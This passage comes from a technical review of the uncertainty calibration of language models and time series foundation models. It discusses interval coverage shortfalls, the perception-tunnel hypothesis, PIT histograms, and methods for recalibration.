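None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. If the intervals are central, about 21% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's PIT values fell outside the band from 0.05 to 0.95, about twice the 10% expected from a calibrated model.

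Discrete outcomes can't explain the shortfall. Many of the answers are counts, and for counts a calibrated forecaster's closed 90% intervals tend to contain the outcome more than 90% of the time. The fair benchmark is therefore, if anything, above 90%.

Correlation between questions can't explain the shortfall either. With 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the questions came in 100 groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation would be 3 points, and 79.1% would still be more than three and a half standard deviations below 90%. However, the 11 models' shortfalls aren't independent results, because all the models answered the same questions.

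Question selection is a more serious concern, because newspapers favour surprising numbers. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated over all quantities, but a number outside its interval is k times as likely to become a question as one inside. Its coverage on the questions is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1k). Selection would explain the whole shortfall if k were 2.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.6 for DeepSeek v3.2. It could therefore account for much of the best model's shortfall, but it doesn't explain the 18-point difference between models that answered the same questions.

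Some of the questions, though, probably raised coverage, because a model could answer them by recall or a quick search. One published example asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they settled in November 2024. Another asks how many people died in an Air India crash in June 2025.

Coverage pooled over the models fell from about 86% on questions where the model made one round of searches to 65% on questions where it made five. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that the harder questions needed more searches. But a calibrated forecaster who recognises a hard question gives a wider interval and keeps the same coverage. The models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were worse, but they didn't widen them enough.

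Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Even a calibrated forecaster would do somewhat worse on the largest answers when questions are grouped by outcome, because that group includes more of the answers that turned out unexpectedly high. This effect is probably small. If answers centre on 100 and vary by two orders of magnitude between questions, and each forecast is uncertain by half an order of magnitude, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would still contain about 87% of the answers above 100,000.

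Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Coverage was too low at all three levels, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. With a normal forecast whose spread was 25% too small, coverage would be 66%, 78% and 86%, so the shortfall would instead shrink from 14 points to 9. A uniformly small spread therefore doesn't fully explain the models' results. The models may widen their intervals too little when asked for more confidence, or their largest errors may be far bigger than a normal distribution would allow.

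More reasoning improved coverage for some models. Coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%. Coverage for GPT-5.4 dropped from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without specifying the 90% level.

Language models aren't overconfident on every task. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) collected language models' 10% and 90% quantiles for effects reported in economics papers. For five models, the interval between these quantiles contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the effects, and chance could explain the differences from the expected 80%. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly overconfident.

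*CausalDS* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals from 12 models contained only 39% of the true values. The models were estimating causal quantities by analysing data, so an unsuitable method could put an interval in the wrong place even if the model calculated its width correctly. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with AI data analysis than with AI forecasting.

### Coverage that stalls as stated confidence rises

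Epstein and colleagues took their estimation questions from Science Olympiad competitions. Each answer is a whole number, the exponent of a power of ten. For example, covering Pennsylvania would take about 10¹³ pennies, so the answer is 13. The main tests used small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Asking for more confidence made little difference to coverage. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini and the predictions of a hypothesis that Epstein and colleagues propose.

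| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Prediction of the hypothesis, β = 0.65 | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

These figures are worse than they look because the answers are whole numbers. If the exponent follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a whole number and rounded to the nearest whole number, a correct central 90% interval covers 98.8% of answers. Rounding could reduce coverage if a model forecast the exact exponent and ignored the rounding. But even with a standard deviation of only 0.3, such a model's 99% intervals would contain about 94% of the rounded answers.

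Epstein and colleagues call their hypothesis the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has a full distribution F for the answer but, on each attempt, uses only a slice of it containing a share β of the probability. The slice starts at a random level I between 0 and 1 − β. The model then states a correct interval for that slice, which runs between F's quantiles at the levels

I + βα/2 and I + β(1 − α/2).

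If F itself is calibrated, the outcome's PIT value falls between these levels with probability β(1 − α). Coverage therefore approaches β as the nominal level approaches 100%. A β of about 0.65 fits the results for GPT-4o-mini.

If the hypothesis holds, the evaluator can correct the interval without knowing β by asking the same question many times, then taking the α/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends. The lower ends lie at levels of F spread evenly over a range of length 1 − β, starting at βα/2, so their α/2 quantile is at level βα/2 + (1 − β)α/2 = α/2, as required.

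The plateau alone is weak evidence for the tunnel, because a model that gave the same interval at every nominal level would also produce a plateau. Asking the same question repeatedly would be a better test. If β is 0.65, the lower ends of the intervals should vary across 35% of the model's full distribution, whereas a model with one narrow interval would give the same lower end each time.

The last column of the table uses the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different whole numbers as the first token of its answer. These form a distribution, so they give a PIT interval for each answer. Intervals built from the most probable numbers had much better coverage than the stated intervals, but a worse interval score at the 90% level (33.3 versus 27.9), because their extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed.

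Epstein and colleagues also corrected the stated intervals with conformal prediction. For each question in a calibration set, they measured how far the answer lay outside the interval, using negative distances for answers inside. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, the method takes the 496th smallest distance and extends every new interval by that amount at both ends. This guarantees average coverage of at least 99% if the new questions resemble the old ones. With the 99% target, the correction lowered the average interval score of three models by 59%. (The abstract gives 54%, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone.) The method adds the same width to every interval, so coverage can still be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones.

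### Full distributions from language models

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for full distributions over 178 quantities. For each quantity, the model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and stated its parameters, which gives an exact PIT value for each answer. The quantities were averages from datasets on US health, salaries and company finance, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Because the conditions were combined at random, the answers were unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

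Renda and colleagues counted how many answers fell in each quarter of the forecast distribution, which is equivalent to a four-bar PIT histogram. The lowest quarter held more than 25% of the answers for every model family, so the models tended to overestimate. For company finance, the highest quarter also held more than 25%, as would happen if the forecasts were too narrow.

The rule for selecting questions could have produced part of this pattern. It kept a subgroup only if adding its conditions changed the average by at least 5%. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a subgroup's average is centred on the overall average, has a standard deviation of 10%, and is calibrated across all subgroups. Discarding the subgroups within 5% of the overall average removes the middle 38% of outcomes. About 41% of the remaining answers then fall in each outer quarter of the forecaster's distribution,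 which makes the forecaster look badly overconfident. The effect is much smaller when subgroup averages differ widely, as they often do for companies' funding.

The binomial tests of the four bars also assume that the questions are independent. The 43 salary questions cover one overall average and 42 subgroup averages, so a wrong belief about the general level of pay would shift many PIT values together.

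Renda and colleagues compared the models' CRPS with that of a simple statistical estimate based on five random records from the relevant group. The best models roughly matched this estimate for company finance, but o4-mini's CRPS was 17% worse for health and 142% worse for salaries. The CRPS alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from misstated uncertainty. Combining o4-mini's distribution with the five records still gave a better estimate than the records alone in about 70% of cases.

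Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published PIT histogram with more than four bins for language models' numerical forecasts. Researchers have published them for other AI systems. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) shows monthly histograms in which AI climate models varied too little and conventional climate models too much. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) examined wind speed distributions that a statistical method had built from an AI weather model's point forecasts. The PIT values clustered around simple fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3, a pattern that showed up with fine bins but was mostly hidden with coarse ones. A four-bin histogram for a language model could hide similar patterns.

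The studies described here tested language models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same developer, so current models may do better than these figures.

### When more capable models have worse upper tails

Merrill and colleagues found a case where more capable language models tended to make better near-term forecasts but worse distant ones. They asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly collapse, then compared each model's accuracy with an index of its general capability based on many benchmarks. In a simulated strategy game, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by the CRPS, was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

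Most of the extra error came from the 90% quantile. Merrill and colleagues measured this with the pinball loss, which for a p-quantile q and an outcome y is

p(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q.

The more capable models extended the growth trend further, which raised their 90% quantiles but changed their 10% quantiles little. If growth then stopped, the 90% quantile was far above the outcome. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before collapsing, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. With linear growth and similar collapses, it was +0.61, so collapse alone doesn't cause the negative correlation.

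The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose those episodes because growth had ended in a reversal. The measles data are better evidence because they include every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, 1,339 state-seasons in total. In those data, the correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks.

Scoring the game forecasts at a single threshold reversed the result. For the quantities in the game that could decline, Merrill and colleagues used the five stated quantiles to estimate the probability of passing one chosen value. The more capable models did better on this measure, with a correlation of +0.50. A forecast can give a good probability for one event even if its upper tail is far too high.

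A calibrated 90% quantile can still have a high pinball loss. Suppose an epidemic ends with 200 weekly cases, and one system had given a 90% quantile of 1,000 cases and another 100,000. Their losses are 80 and 9,980. The outcome is below both quantiles, as it should be in 90% of cases, so it doesn't count against either system's coverage. Merrill and colleagues note that the higher quantiles matched the peaks of severe measles seasons better. The more capable models could therefore have the right share of outcomes below the 90% quantile and still get a worse CRPS because their forecasts are less sharp.

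Some forecasts were plainly wrong, though. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual value.

### Why two studies of time series models reached different conclusions

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five time series foundation models on six datasets, including hourly product reviews, blood glucose levels and monthly US patent counts. They collected the nine deciles of each forecast for each of the next 64 steps, which is enough for a PIT histogram with ten bars. They pooled all steps and measured error as the average distance between the empirical CDF of the PIT and the diagonal at those nine levels.

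On every dataset except patents, this error was between 1.2 and 7.7 percentage points. Adler and colleagues treat errors below about 5 points as good, but an error of that size can still matter. A normal forecast with a spread 25% too small has an error of 4.5 points, but its 90% intervals cover only 78% of outcomes.

They checked for systematic over- or underconfidence by averaging the coverage of the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, which should be 50%. Outside the patent data, the average ranged from about 40% to 56%, so they concluded that the models were not systematically over- or underconfident. On patents, all five models were overconfident, and the decile errors were between 15 and 26 points.

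The foundation models were better calibrated than ARIMA, a standard statistical method, but that comparison is weak evidence. On artificial data of pure noise, the ARIMA results match those of a forecast with twice the correct spread. A correctly fitted ARIMA model should describe such data almost perfectly, so the software or its settings may have been at fault.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reached a less favourable conclusion in November 2026, after testing 14 models on 55 datasets and variants. It calculated the decile error over all forecast steps together, for each step separately, and for each step among forecasts with similar predicted values. The third calculation tests quantile calibration. The table gives average errors in percentage points for seven of the models.

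| Model | Form of the forecast | All steps pooled | By step | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Formula with parameters | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities over bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins, then samples | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
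| Sundial-Base | Samples | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Pooling forecasts can hide large calibration errors. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.8 percentage points, but at some hours of the day the share of outcomes below a decile was wrong by up to 38 points. Errors can also cancel between high and low predictions. When the same model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, as part of a wider pattern in which high predictions were too high and low predictions too low.

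Chance explains some of the increase across the table, because splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each group. With 50 independent forecasts per step, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average by-step error of about 4.8 points. The evaluation therefore compared the results with those from shuffled or resampled data that lacked the pattern. Differences between steps were significant in 82% of model-dataset combinations and differences between predicted values in 65%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

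Ties also distort these errors. At night, a perfect forecast of solar power puts all its probability on zero, so every outcome is at or below every decile and the average error is 50 points. But the extra error from grouping by predicted value fell only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3 points, without the datasets where more than 5% of outcomes shared one value.

The two studies agree closely where they measured the same thing. Averaged over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, the pooled error was 5.8 points for Chronos-Bolt and 5.6 for TiRex, compared with 5.1 and 5.0 in the 2026 evaluation. The later study's results looked worse partly because it split the errors more finely. It also included models with large pooled errors, such as Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Adler and colleagues' conclusion about over- and underconfidence concerned the direction of errors, and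 large errors in opposite directions can cancel out across datasets.

Both studies found worse calibration over long horizons. Some models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so they treat their own predictions as new data to forecast further. If a model continues from its median alone, it discards the uncertainty about the steps it has already predicted. Adler and colleagues found that all the models extended in this way were overconfident in forecasts of 256 steps. Sampling many possible paths gave better calibration than continuing from a few quantiles.

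Tests of other models give mixed results. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a later version than either study used, on simulated series. At every series length, its 80% intervals covered 80% to 83% of outcomes on average, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. *TinyCast* (2026) describes a very small model whose 80% intervals covered 68% of outcomes.

### Recalibrating with the PIT's own distribution

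When past PIT values are not uniform, recalibration uses their empirical CDF to correct later forecasts. Let R be the CDF of the past PIT values. Recalibration replaces the forecast CDF F(y) with R(F(y)), which changes a PIT value Z to R(Z). If R is continuous and future PIT values follow the same distribution, then R(Z) is uniform by the PIT theorem applied to Z.

Recalibration relabels the quantiles. If 20% of past outcomes fell below the stated 10% quantile, that quantile becomes the 20% quantile. Isotonic recalibration, which Kuleshov and co-authors proposed, fits a relabeling function R that never decreases, so the quantiles stay in order.

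Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle covered only 77% of outcomes. In earlier forecasts, 5% of outcomes had fallen below the model's 2.1% quantile and 95% below its 97.5% quantile. Using those two quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval raised coverage to 91% on later data.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested this method on 42 of the datasets, generally learning R from the first 20% of forecasts and checking the rest. On average, recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37% and the by-step error by 19%. The by-step error fell in 62% of model-dataset pairs. Models with the largest pooled errors improved most. Recalibration reduced the pooled error by about 60% for Chronos-T5 and Sundial, and by 12% for Chronos-Bolt-Base.

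When the evaluators chose the 20% at random instead, the by-step error fell in 80% of combinations and the pooled error fell by 67%. This is probably because PIT distributions change over time, so a random split makes the calibration data more like the test data. Anyone correcting real forecasts has only past data to learn from, so the chronological results are more relevant.

A single function R can't correct errors that cancel between steps. Suppose 60% of outcomes fall below the stated median one day ahead and 40% two days ahead. The pooled share is 50%, so recalibration doesn't change the median. Replacing it with a lower quantile would improve the one-day forecasts and worsen the two-day ones, and a higher quantile would do the reverse. The evaluation proves that no single R can bring the by-step error below half the amount hidden by pooling, which is 5 of the 10 points in this example.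 For Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts, recalibration raised the by-step error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

The correction is also unreliable beyond the levels used to learn it. When the evaluators learned R only from the deciles, isotonic recalibration gave the 1% quantile the label meant for the 10% quantile, and the average error there rose from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, reduced the error to 3.9 points. A single 90% interval gives R at only two levels, so an evaluator correcting a language model's whole distribution this way should ask for more quantiles.

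### Why time series models may be better calibrated

Adler and colleagues suggest that time series models avoid the usual overconfidence because developers train them on a loss that rewards correct quantiles, but the training loss can't be the whole explanation. The Moirai models in the 2026 evaluation were instead trained to give high probability to the actual outcomes, and they were calibrated about as well as the best quantile models. Chronos-T5 was also trained this way, with the possible values divided into bins, and its calibration was much worse.

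The shape of the forecast distribution also affects calibration. Adler and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with different output layers. Layers that produced quantiles, a heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture of distributions had similar errors, while those restricted to a normal distribution gave intervals that were too wide.

Language models' basic training rewards good probabilities for the next token, but it doesn't directly reward written intervals with the right coverage. This may explain why GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities gave much better coverage than its written intervals.

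The tasks also differ, since a time series model usually sees hundreds of past values of the quantity it forecasts, whereas many news questions concern one-off events. None of these studies tested both types of model on the same forecasting questions, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks.
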